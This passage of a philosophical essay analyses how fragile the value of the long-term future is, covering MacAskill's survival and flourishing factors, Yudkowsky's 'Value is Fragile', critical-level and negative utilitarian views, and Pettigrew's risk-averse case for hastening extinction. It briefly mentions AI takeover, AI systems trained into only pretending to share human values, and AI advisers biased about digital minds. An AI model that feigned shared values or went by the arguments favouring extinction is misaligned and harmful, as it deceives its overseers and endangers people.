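So uncertainty about the tail is a good reason to care about reaching the very best uses, but it is weak evidence that a typical future will miss most of the available value. The calculation also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both cases. This is reasonable if the uncertainty is about what future technology can do, but much less clear if it is about which theory of value is right.

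### Survival and what comes after it

If most of the possible value depends on what people do with the stars, Bostrom's advice to put safety before speed leaves out a third way to improve the future. In "Introducing Better Futures", the first essay of his series, MacAskill divides the value of the future into two factors:

Expected value = S × F

S, which MacAskill calls "Surviving", is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century through extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. F, or "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. He estimates S at about 0.8 and F at about 0.1, which makes the expected value about 0.08.

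Raising S to 1 would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising F to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. An increase in F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing the whole risk to survival. The ratio grows quickly as survival becomes safer and flourishing less likely:

| S | F | Loss from imperfect survival | Loss from imperfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
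| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Each loss is what people would gain by fixing that factor completely and leaving the other alone.

A low F reduces the benefits of safer settlement and earlier settlement in the same proportion, so Bostrom's comparison of safety with speed does not change. But both benefits shrink relative to the gain from using the stars better.

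A linear view alone does not make F as low as 0.1. Fussiness describes futures in which people make no more effort than today to bring about the best outcome. F averages over every surviving future, including those in which people try hard and succeed. A 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of something close to worthless would also give an F of 0.1. MacAskill's estimate therefore also depends on the claim that future people will probably neither aim at the best outcome nor secure most of it by trading with others.

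### Can anyone raise the second factor?

A loss can be large even if people can prevent little of it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and concludes only that work on flourishing is "in the same ballpark" of priority as work on survival. Work on flourishing has the advantage of being more neglected, since almost everyone has selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe but few have selfish reasons to make the distant future as good as possible.

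With his figures, one percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as one percentage point of S. Work on survival is still the better choice if the same effort would raise S by more than eight times as many points as it would raise F. That could easily be so, because the narrow target that makes the loss so large also makes it hard to reduce. On a linear view, a one-point rise in F is an enormous change, such as putting an extra 1% of all reachable resources to their best use in every surviving future.

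Proportions give a fairer comparison. Because the two factors multiply, raising either by 1% of its current value does the same amount of good. F still has much more room for improvement, since it could rise tenfold from 0.1, while S can rise by at most a quarter from 0.8.

Readers raised related doubts in the comments on a newsletter from Forethought, the research organisation that published the series. MacAskill had argued that work on AI safety and biological risks looked intractable a decade ago, until concerted effort made progress possible. One reader asked whether anyone is safer as a result. Progress in a research field is weaker evidence than a measurable fall in risk, and work on flourishing may have even less to measure.

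Another reader argued that if the risk of catastrophe is especially high in the next few years, people should reduce it first and turn to flourishing afterwards. The reply accepted the basic point, provided others will take up the postponed work later, but called the case for waiting "generally overstated". Waiting would be harmful if early decisions fix who controls the stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that in the first periods of settlement, settlers will claim essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and that settlement could begin within years or decades if AI drives very rapid industrial growth.

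MacAskill also gives a reason, which he credits to Philip Trammell, to value survival less than the formula suggests. A world that only just avoids extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so F is probably below average in the worlds saved by work to prevent extinction. He sees little reason to think, conversely, that worlds where people manage to raise F are especially unlikely to survive.

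The formula leaves out some ordinary reasons to prevent a catastrophe, such as not wanting to die or lose one's family. MacAskill accepts that these are important moral reasons, and that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

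## When value needs many ingredients at once

On a linear view, the best future repeats a single arrangement of matter as often as resources allow. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky used a very similar future as an example of losing nearly everything of value. He imagined a mind with every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind would replay one highly optimised experience for the rest of time, as far into the universe as it could reach.

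Yudkowsky claims that any future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. In another of his examples, a mind enjoys the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether it has discovered, loved or befriended anything. In a third, an unconscious machine makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a machine is possible.

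He denies that this is a prejudice against strange beings. He would welcome a galaxy of creatures whose pleasures he could never understand. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and if nothing in the future has that wish, nothing will act on it. He also doesn't expect every intelligent mind to get bored. Most possible minds that maximise something would explore only while it was useful, then repeat the best option they had found.

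Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is about futures controlled by something other than human values. If people stay in charge, they will go on getting bored and wanting real friends, even if nobody tries to bring about the best outcome. MacAskill counts a permanent loss of control to AI as a failure to survive, so the risk of a takeover by a mind that lacks boredom would mainly affect his estimate of the chance of survival. A value system can therefore be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense and still be easygoing. It is fussy only if a future run by ordinary people is also likely to lose most of what it values.

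### Complexity, missing ingredients and small errors

It helps to separate three claims about human values:

- Complexity: no short description captures what people value.
- Missing ingredients: leaving out one thing people value can destroy nearly all the value of a future.
- Small errors: getting one of those things slightly wrong can do the same.

*Complexity of value*, an article on AI goals, states the complexity claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Complexity alone doesn't make value fragile. If the value of a future were the sum of a thousand equally important goods, a full description would be long, but losing one good would remove only a thousandth of the total. If value were instead happiness multiplied by freedom, the description would be very short, but losing either one would reduce the value to zero.

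The examples in *Value is Fragile* support the claim about missing ingredients, though Yudkowsky says only that losing some single ingredients would be fatal and losing others would not. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes a different remark by Yudkowsky that bears on the claim about small errors. If someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall "off rapidly".

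If value is a product of its ingredients, setting one factor to zero makes the product zero, but lowering one factor by 10% lowers the product by only 10%. Small errors become disastrous only when there are many of them. Five factors that are each 10% too low leave 59% of the value, while a hundred leave less than 0.003%.

### The multiplicative model

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a product to explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise wonderful future. In their model, value depends on N factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

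V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

A future of happy and free clones would do badly on diversity, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an illustration with six factors, whose values are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

Since each factor averages 0.5, the mean of V is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the mean is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the 99.9th percentile the best feasible future here, although their definition uses the 99.99th.

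This discrepancy affects whether the model passes their illustrative test for fussiness, that fewer than 1% of futures are mostly great. They don't calculate that share, but it follows from the model. With five factors, the probability that V is greater than x is:

P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln x

If the best feasible future is the 99.9th percentile, a future needs a V of at least 0.24 to be mostly great, and about 1.6% of futures meet that threshold. If it is the 99.99th percentile, where V is about 0.64, the threshold rises to 0.32 and only about 0.6% of futures meet it. Whether the value system counts as fussy therefore depends on which of these percentiles is used.

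The share of futures that are mostly great also falls as the number of factors rises. If the best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, the share is about 16% with two factors, 4% with three and 1.5% with four. Mostly-great futures are rare with either four or five factors, so the exact 1% threshold matters little.

A future can reach 0.32 with all five factors at about 0.8, or with four perfect factors and one at 0.32. If any factor is below 0.32, the future can't be mostly great, however high the others are.

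The five futures used for comparison have no definite scores here, because their units measure how much a future contains, not how well it does on each factor. But if scale isn't one of the factors, common-sense utopia and wide utopia must score the same, since they contain the same kind of society. If that society rated 0.9 on every factor, it would score 0.59 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.92, and count as near-best. Lowering one factor to 0.1 would reduce its score to about 0.10.

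### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that factors are independent, can fall to zero and combine by multiplication. All three assumptions make great futures rarer. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, keeping five factors and the 99.99th percentile. The calculations are new, and none of the alternatives comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill.

| How the five factors behave | Best feasible V | Share of futures that are mostly great |
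|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, but no factor can fall below 0.5 | 0.81 | 8% |
| Multiplied, but all five always have the same value | About 1 | 13% |
| Independent, but averaged instead of multiplied | 0.92 | 62% |

Factors might rise and fall together because they share a cause. For instance, a society with free debate and honest institutions might make fewer mistakes of every kind. Even an occasional common cause makes mostly great futures more likely. If the five factors match in one future out of five and are independent in the rest, about 2.7% of futures are mostly great. The common cause can't be a new, serious effort to bring about the best outcome, because the definition of fussiness excludes that.

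A higher floor greatly increases the share of futures that are mostly great, to about 95% if no factor can fall below 0.8. Happiness might well have a high floor in a rich and free society, because miserable people would notice and could do something about it. It is harder to see what would provide a floor for a factor whose absence nobody notices.

The choice between multiplying and adding the ingredients matters most, and there is little evidence for multiplying. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth has a roughly lognormal distribution, as it would if it were the product of many factors. But this is evidence about how people become rich, not about how good things combine to make a future valuable.

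Their other example is someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing might be much closer to a typical person's than to that of someone with one of the best lives. This may be true, but pain and depression also make friendship, work and leisure worse, so the example lowers several factors at once, whereas a flaw that nobody in a society notices need not make anything else worse.

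### Flaws that nobody notices

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways a rich society could lose much of its potential value even if everyone in it approved of how things were going. The list is their reply to an easygoing liberal, who might think abundance and freedom are enough because what matters is that people can live as they wish.

Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, provides several. Suppose the same resources could support either a hundred billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each, or ten trillion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, which adds up wellbeing, the larger population is five times as good. If it is also the best feasible future, the smaller one scores 0.2.

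On a critical-level view, the value of a life is its wellbeing minus some positive level, so a life below that level subtracts value. If the level is 10, the smaller population is worth 9 trillion and the larger one is worth minus 50 trillion, which is worse than extinction. Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing, and one that gave most weight to the average would also favour the smaller population. People in both populations could be glad to be alive, so neither society would have an obvious reason to think it had chosen wrongly.

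Short lives raise the same problem. A digital mind might run for a single task, enjoy every moment and then shut down. Its lifetime wellbeing could still be below the critical level because its life was so short. A future full of such minds might be excellent on the total view but worse than an empty future on a critical-level view.

The treatment of digital minds could go wrong in other ways. If people own them as they own software today, the minds might suffer, or just have much worse lives than they could have had. Shutting them down or heavily altering them could mean death on an enormous scale, which would be a further problem if death is bad in itself. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their work, and the inequality between them and humans might be unjust.

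Giving digital minds full rights instead would be unsafe on some views. Suppose ten billion humans voted in the same elections as a million digital minds, and the number of digital minds doubled every year. Digital minds would be the majority within 14 years. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might see the result as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways a society could persist in such a mistake. People might hold the wrong moral beliefs, or hold the right ones and act out of self-interest anyway. AI advisers with biased training might persuade them that digital minds are mere tools. A minority with the right beliefs could be outvoted.

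Other flaws on the list involve wellbeing. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would find a universe of blissful machines with no autonomy or growth nearly worthless, while a universe of achievement, understanding and love would be a terrible waste if only pleasant experience counted. A liberal society might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries now ban recreational drugs, or its first powerful generation might lock in its values before thinking them through.

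Impatience could also lead to very large losses. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a choice in the year 2100 that improves the next year but makes each year worse by half as much for about a million years, starting in 2250. The total loss is roughly half a million times the gain. At a 2% annual discount rate, the discounted loss is still slightly larger than the gain, although they say that people with this rate would accept the trade. At 3%, the discounted loss is only about a fifth of the gain, so the trade looks attractive.

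The list is persuasive evidence that a contented society could be making a serious mistake. But its length is a poor guide to how many factors the multiplicative model should have, because the items come from many moral views and no single view counts them all as flaws. A utilitarian who cares only about experience, for example, has no objection in principle to owning contented digital minds. To show that a particular value system is fussy, one would have to count only the flaws that matter on that system and estimate how likely each is.

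Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest why great futures might seem closer than they are. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then get it and want something else. Societies might make the same mistake about utopia. But if people always adjust their expectations this way, the feeling that something important is still missing is unreliable evidence too.

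### How bad are small errors?

Yudkowsky's examples remove an ingredient completely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that such examples show little about smaller errors, which seem more likely in an AI that learns human values from many examples. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn from photographs rarely leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, and forgetting boredom is a similar mistake, the kind people make when they write down human values from memory.

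Grace says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She doesn't see why an AI would ruin the future if it had a slightly different concept of justice, or cared a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy. But she accepts that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share human values, and whose real values could be almost anything.

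The best argument Carlsmith knows for thinking that small errors in values matter relies on a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to maximise it. Two sets of values may agree closely about the range of situations people normally encounter, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range, where the two may no longer be correlated. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong values might then be no better, by the right values, than an option picked at random. If most arrangements of matter are worthless, that option probably will be too.

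The same distinction applies to faces. Producing a typical face is a different task from searching all possible images for the one a computer rates most face-like, and such a search can end in an image that people see as noise. So Grace's comparison is more reassuring about systems that imitate what people value than about systems that maximize a learned measure of it.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, since it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. For a fussy value system, the loss also depends on whether anyone would optimise that hard. A civilisation with slightly wrong values that left people to live varied lives might lose little value, while one that covered every planet with its favourite experience could lose nearly all of it.

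### Futures run by other people

Humans don't all have the same values either. Grace argues that they would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall within the range of human values, its control of the future should be no worse, on average, than control by other humans. She adds that this could still be a huge loss for someone whose ideal future is vastly better, by their standards, than anyone else's.

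Carlsmith points out that some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in a machine that simulates a perfect life. By the standard of *Value is Fragile*, a future that fully realised their values would be almost worthless. He adds that even people who all want to maximise pleasure might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure and regard one another's universes as wasted. If the standard is applied strictly enough, even a person's own future self would fail it, because their values might shift a little after they read a book or fall in love.

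AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) gives a less exotic example. A utilitarian and a Christian may work together to reduce poverty today. But with enough power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a radical loss.

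One reply is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. AI Impacts treats this as an open possibility, while Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The hypothesis would have to be true of the people who hold power, and they might never reflect in the right way.

Without such agreement, it is hard to believe both that small errors destroy nearly all value and that most humans could be trusted with the future. Trusting other people means thinking that value can survive differences as large as those between a utilitarian and a Christian, in which case it could also survive similar errors in an AI. Anyone who still insists that small errors are fatal must accept that most futures run by other humans are nearly worthless too. This conclusion is uncomfortable but consistent, and it is roughly what a very fussy value system implies.

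Carlsmith thinks many humans would create something far better than a universe of paperclips. In his view, much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent takes control of everything and optimises as hard as it can. People have always lived alongside others with different values, and checks and balances have kept them from finding out what each would do with unlimited power. But he doesn't think dividing power is enough, since a universe shared between AIs that want staples and others that want thumbtacks might be little better than one full of paperclips.

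## When most lives count as worse than nothing

A universe full of paperclips has about the same value as extinction, because nobody in it lives well or badly. On a few value systems, a universe full of contented people is worse than either. On those systems, settling the stars would multiply the harm, so delaying it would be a benefit.

### A critical level above most lives

On a critical-level view, a life subtracts value if its welfare is below some level c. A future in which N people have an average welfare of w is then worth:

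V = N × (w − c)

Welfare needs a zero point. *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) counts a life as neutral if it has the same welfare as a life with no good or bad components. Setting the critical level c at this neutral level gives the total view.

People usually set a higher level to escape what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, however wonderful the lives of ten billion people are, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If c is positive, adding lives barely worth living makes things worse. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion*, call this an "ethically attractive" way out.

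Suppose every settled star supports 10¹¹ people, everyone in both futures is free and happy with a welfare of 10, and the critical level is 20. Common-sense utopia is then worth 10¹¹ × (10 − 20) = −10¹². Wide utopia has the same society around 10²² stars, so it is worth −10³⁴.

The best feasible future is still far better than extinction. It gets a hundred times as much out of each star, so with the same number of people their welfare is 1,000, and the total is 10³³ × 980, or nearly 10³⁶. Someone with this value system could therefore favour settling the stars as a gamble. If settlement leads either to the best feasible future or to wide utopia, it beats extinction as long as the chance of the best feasible future is above about 1%. That chance depends heavily on the critical level:

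| Critical level | Score of wide utopia | Chance of the best feasible future at which settlement equals extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | None needed |
| 5 | 0.005 | None needed |
| 20 | −0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | −0.1 | 9% |
| 500 | −0.98 | 49% |

If the critical level is above 1,000, even the best feasible future is worse than extinction. But wanting to avoid the repugnant conclusion is little reason to set the level even as high as 20. If a wonderfully happy person has a welfare of 10, a level of 5 is enough to keep lives barely worth living from counting as positive, and both utopias still have positive value.

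### The reversed sign of delay

Bostrom's lower estimate is that each second of delay prevents more than 10¹³ biological human lives. If each of those lives has a welfare of 10 and the critical level is 20, each has a value of −10, so a second of delay prevents a loss of more than 10¹⁴.

His comparison between safety and speed also reverses. Delay postpones the harm by only a few years out of billions, so slightly reducing the chance that settlement ever happens is worth far more than a long delay. Making the settlers' lives better would be worth even more than preventing settlement. If everyone in wide utopia had a welfare of 30 instead of 10, its value would rise from −10³⁴ to +10³⁴, while preventing it would only raise the total to 0.

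### The sadistic conclusion

The best-known objection to critical levels is that they imply it can be better to add a few miserable people than many happy ones. With a critical level of 20, adding one person with a welfare of −100 lowers the total by 120, while adding thirteen people with a welfare of 10 each lowers it by 130. If those are the only options, adding the miserable person is better. Arrhenius called this the sadistic conclusion.

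In a stronger version, however terrible the lives in one population are, some population of people with good lives is worse. A star with 10¹¹ people in torment, at a welfare of −1,000 each, is worth about −10¹⁴, so almost 10²⁰ such stars together would be better than wide utopia. Lowering the critical level only changes which good lives lead to this result. At a level of 5, wide utopia avoids the problem, but for any number of tormented people, a large enough population with a welfare of 4 would still be worse. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no critical-level principle avoids both this strong sadistic conclusion and the repugnant conclusion.

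Subramanian argues in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* that the sadistic conclusion may be less of a threat than it appears. *Embracing the sadistic conclusion*, a LessWrong post, defends it as reasonable. One reader objected that the post's examples are too complicated. For instance, anyone asked about creating a permanent underclass will also think of the harm of living beneath other people, which a fair test would leave out. Wide utopia avoids this complication because it has no underclass, and the verdict in that case is very hard to believe.

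A high critical level also implies that most people alive today make the world worse by existing, though it gives no reason to kill them. If the critical level is 20, someone with a lifetime welfare of 10 contributes −10. If she dies halfway through and her welfare is only 5, she contributes −15. The critical level is subtracted once, when a person comes into existence, and every good year after that adds value. Extinction through falling birth rates is therefore very different from extinction through a massacre on this value system, even though both leave the same empty universe.

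### Negative utilitarianism

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering makes a moral appeal for help, and that nothing similar calls on us to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. Strict negative utilitarians turn this into a complete theory of value, on which suffering subtracts and happiness adds nothing:

V = −(total suffering)

No future can score above 0 on this formula, so the best feasible future is at most as good as extinction. The usual scale from 0 to 1 can't be used, because its two ends coincide. In the flawed best future, bads the size of one common-sense utopia make the whole universe worse than an empty one, and the 10²⁴ units of goods don't offset them. Common-sense utopia also falls below 0 if its animals suffer even a little, and wide utopia is then 10²² times worse.

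Moorhouse and MacAskill describe strict negative utilitarianism as a limiting case. A view that caps the value of a future's goods but not the disvalue of its bads gets very close to strict negative utilitarianism as the cap is lowered. Milder forms of negative utilitarianism only give suffering extra weight. If suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, the flawed best future is worth 10²⁴ − 1,000 units, which is still almost perfect.

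In 1958, R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian ruler with a weapon that could painlessly destroy humanity would have to use it. The ruler could not reply, as a critical-level utilitarian could, that people who already exist have good years to lose. Knutsson replied that other forms of consequentialism face objections at least as persuasive. For example, a total utilitarian would have to kill everyone if happier beings could then take our place. This is a fair point against total utilitarians, but it doesn't help negative utilitarians answer people who reject both theories.

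Small pains cause another problem. If a pinprick is a billionth as bad as a life of torture, then a population of 10³³ blissful people who each suffer one pinprick is as bad as 10²⁴ lives of torture. Some negative utilitarians avoid this conclusion by holding that no number of trivial pains can outweigh extreme suffering. This lets them treat pinpricks as unimportant in practice, but a large population with no extreme suffering may be as unlikely as one with no pinpricks.

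Even a strict negative utilitarian may want humanity to survive for a while. Bernard Williams suggested that if we took on the suffering of every creature, we would annihilate the planet, and other planets like it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that reaching those other planets would take time, so wanting to prevent great suffering can be a reason to delay human extinction.

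### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar does not deny that pleasure is good. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he compares a person's existence with the alternative in which that person never exists:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good, because there is none |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad that there is none |

Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. So he thinks never existing is better than existing with respect to pain, and no worse with respect to pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is a harm if the life contains any pain, even a single pinprick in a life of bliss. A life with no pain would be neither better nor worse than never existing.

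Benatar supports the asymmetry by arguing that it explains common judgments. We feel sad for people who suffer in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. The same reasoning applies to an unsettled galaxy, so for Benatar there is no astronomical waste.

But perhaps we feel no sadness about the island because there is nobody to feel sad for. If so, there is also nobody to feel glad for when an island has no suffering inhabitants, and the absence of pain is merely "not bad" too. Whether existence is a harm would then depend on how much pleasure and pain a life contains.

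Benatar answers with an analogy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill but lacks the ability to recover quickly. That ability is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. The analogy works if pleasure is like a medicine, which is useful only to someone with a problem. Most people think pleasure is also good in itself, so they have little reason to accept the analogy.

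Like the critical-level utilitarian, Benatar separates starting a life from ending one. He thinks a life that was not worth starting can still be worth continuing, so he hopes people will stop having children but does not want anyone to kill those who already exist.

### A small upside and a huge downside

Extinction can also come out ahead on value systems that count happiness in full, up to a point. The table in which Moorhouse and MacAskill put common-sense utopia at 0.8 includes one with a limit on how good a future can be but none on how bad, and its worst feasible future is worth −10,000. If q is the chance of the worst future and every other surviving future is worth v, survival beats extinction only if:

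(1 − q) × v > 10,000 × q

If every other future is perfect, v is 1, and a chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst future cancels out their value. If the alternative is common-sense utopia, a chance of one in 12,500 is enough. If other futures average only 0.1, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough.

The result depends on the figure of −10,000, which is only an example. If the worst future were as bad as the best is good, its chance would have to exceed 50% for extinction to be better than a gamble between the two. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a large figure by arguing that someone could always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it bigger or its suffering worse. They also mention that human extinction might not remove the danger, because aliens could settle the same stars and be even more likely to create something terrible.

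### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, starts with an ordinary total view on which pleasure and pain count equally, and changes only the attitude to risk. A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that tries to secure a long and happy future, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end for humanity. The Happy Future Fund also slightly raises the chance of a long and miserable future, because its efforts might make the future long without making it happy.

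He revised the figures later that year in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*:

| Future | Value, in years of extremely happy life | Chance if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each charity changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures shift in proportion. The Happy Future Fund then adds about a billion very happy years in expectation, because a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one.

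Pettigrew replaces expected value with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. The weight of an outcome with utility u is no longer its probability but:

R(chance of at least u) − R(chance of more than u)

If R(x) = x, each outcome's weight is its probability. If R(x) = xⁿ and n is greater than 1, bad outcomes get more weight than this and good ones get less. With n = 1.5, a birdwatcher would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as a guaranteed 35. Pettigrew finds that for any n above 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is the best choice and the Happy Future Fund is the worst.

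The formula gives little weight to an extra chance of the long happy future because that future is so unlikely. If its existing probability is p, a small extra chance of it counts only pⁿ⁻¹ times as much as an equal extra chance of the long miserable future. With p at one in 100,000 and n at 1.5, that is about 1/316. The Happy Future Fund would therefore have to increase the chance of the happy future by about 316 times as much as it increases the chance of the miserable one to break even, and it increases it by only 100 times as much.

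The argument therefore needs a very pessimistic estimate of p. If a long happy future had a 10% chance and a long miserable one 0.1%, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely, but the penalty would shrink to about 1/3. The same cautious donor should then support the Happy Future Fund.

Pettigrew considers changing the theory of value instead. If great art and science are good in themselves, they make a happy future better, but nothing equivalent makes a miserable future worse. He thinks this might restore the case for human survival but finds the change a little ad hoc. In January he hoped he had made it "pretty plausible" that longtermists should work towards extinction. By August he was agnostic about whether to accept that conclusion or reject the assumptions behind it.

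### Whose caution counts?

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that anyone whose choice could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are averse to risk, even a bold donor might have to choose cautiously on behalf of future generations.

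Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a woman could have a child now who would grow up cautious and face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life. Or she could wait and have a different child, who would grow up loving risk and have a satisfactory life. Either choice turns out to be wrong, because the cautious child's attitude to risk favours having waited, while the risk-loving child's favours having taken the gamble.

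### Would hastening extinction help?

According to Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, even a very cautious person has a better option than extinction: working directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it makes a middling or happy future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Such work may be hard to find, however. MacAskill notes that many people who focus on preventing astronomical suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to do so.

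Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully. People want children, so voluntary extinction is very unlikely, and the other methods include nuclear war, engineered diseases and reckless development of AI. A failed attempt could leave survivors in the kind of future it was meant to prevent.

Their argument for working directly against misery assumes that a middling future is better than extinction. This holds for Pettigrew's donor, but not for a strict negative utilitarian or for someone whose critical level is above the welfare of most future people. On these views, turning a miserable future into a middling one does some good, but extinction would do more. The danger of a failed attempt still applies, and people who hold these views have a strong reason to take it seriously because they care most about avoiding bad lives.

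## Putting a cap on value

Pettigrew's cautious donor avoids long shots by giving bad outcomes extra weight. A cap on value also discourages long shots, because it limits how much the best outcome can be worth.

On a linear view, total value has no upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On this view, the gamble has an expected value of at least 0.000009 and the guarantee has a value of 10⁻²⁴, so the gamble is about 10¹⁹ times as good. On a capped (or "bounded") view, total value cannot exceed some limit. If common-sense utopia reaches half of that limit, no gamble with less than a 50% chance of success can be better.

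### Tiny chances of huge value

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹.

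Every swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of risky prospects must be one of the following:

- Reckless: it gives up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough.
- Timid: it sometimes turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight fall in probability.
- Non-transitive: it rejects transitivity, one of the four assumptions behind the scale from 0 to 1.

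For people who maximise expected value, being timid is the same as having a cap on value, and being reckless is the same as having none. Suppose that x years of life are worth x/(1 + x), which never exceeds 1. The dying person should then stop after three swaps, with a 99.7% chance of a thousand years. A fourth swap would multiply the years by ten but add less than 0.001 to their value, which does not make up for the extra risk.

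Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one life, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. If value adds up without limit, the research has the higher expected value even when its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

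Most people find this verdict hard to believe, but Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities deserve much weight. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people treated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These results show that people often round small probabilities down to zero when they shouldn't, but not how much weight a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ should get.

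Wilkinson relies more on the problems with rejecting fanaticism. One problem is that decisions come to depend on distant events that they can't affect. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one plan has a tiny chance of creating some lives in our galaxy. Another would create a trillion times as many lives, with a chance more than a trillion times as high. The second plan seems obviously better. But suppose that whenever it would succeed, another galaxy happens to be full of happy people already. If those people bring total value close to the cap, the second plan adds almost nothing, and a timid theory can rank it no higher than the first.

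Another of their examples is a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change it so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the other 1%. A further change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. Each change seems a clear improvement, but after a thousand of them the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about the final raffle has to reject at least one of the changes.

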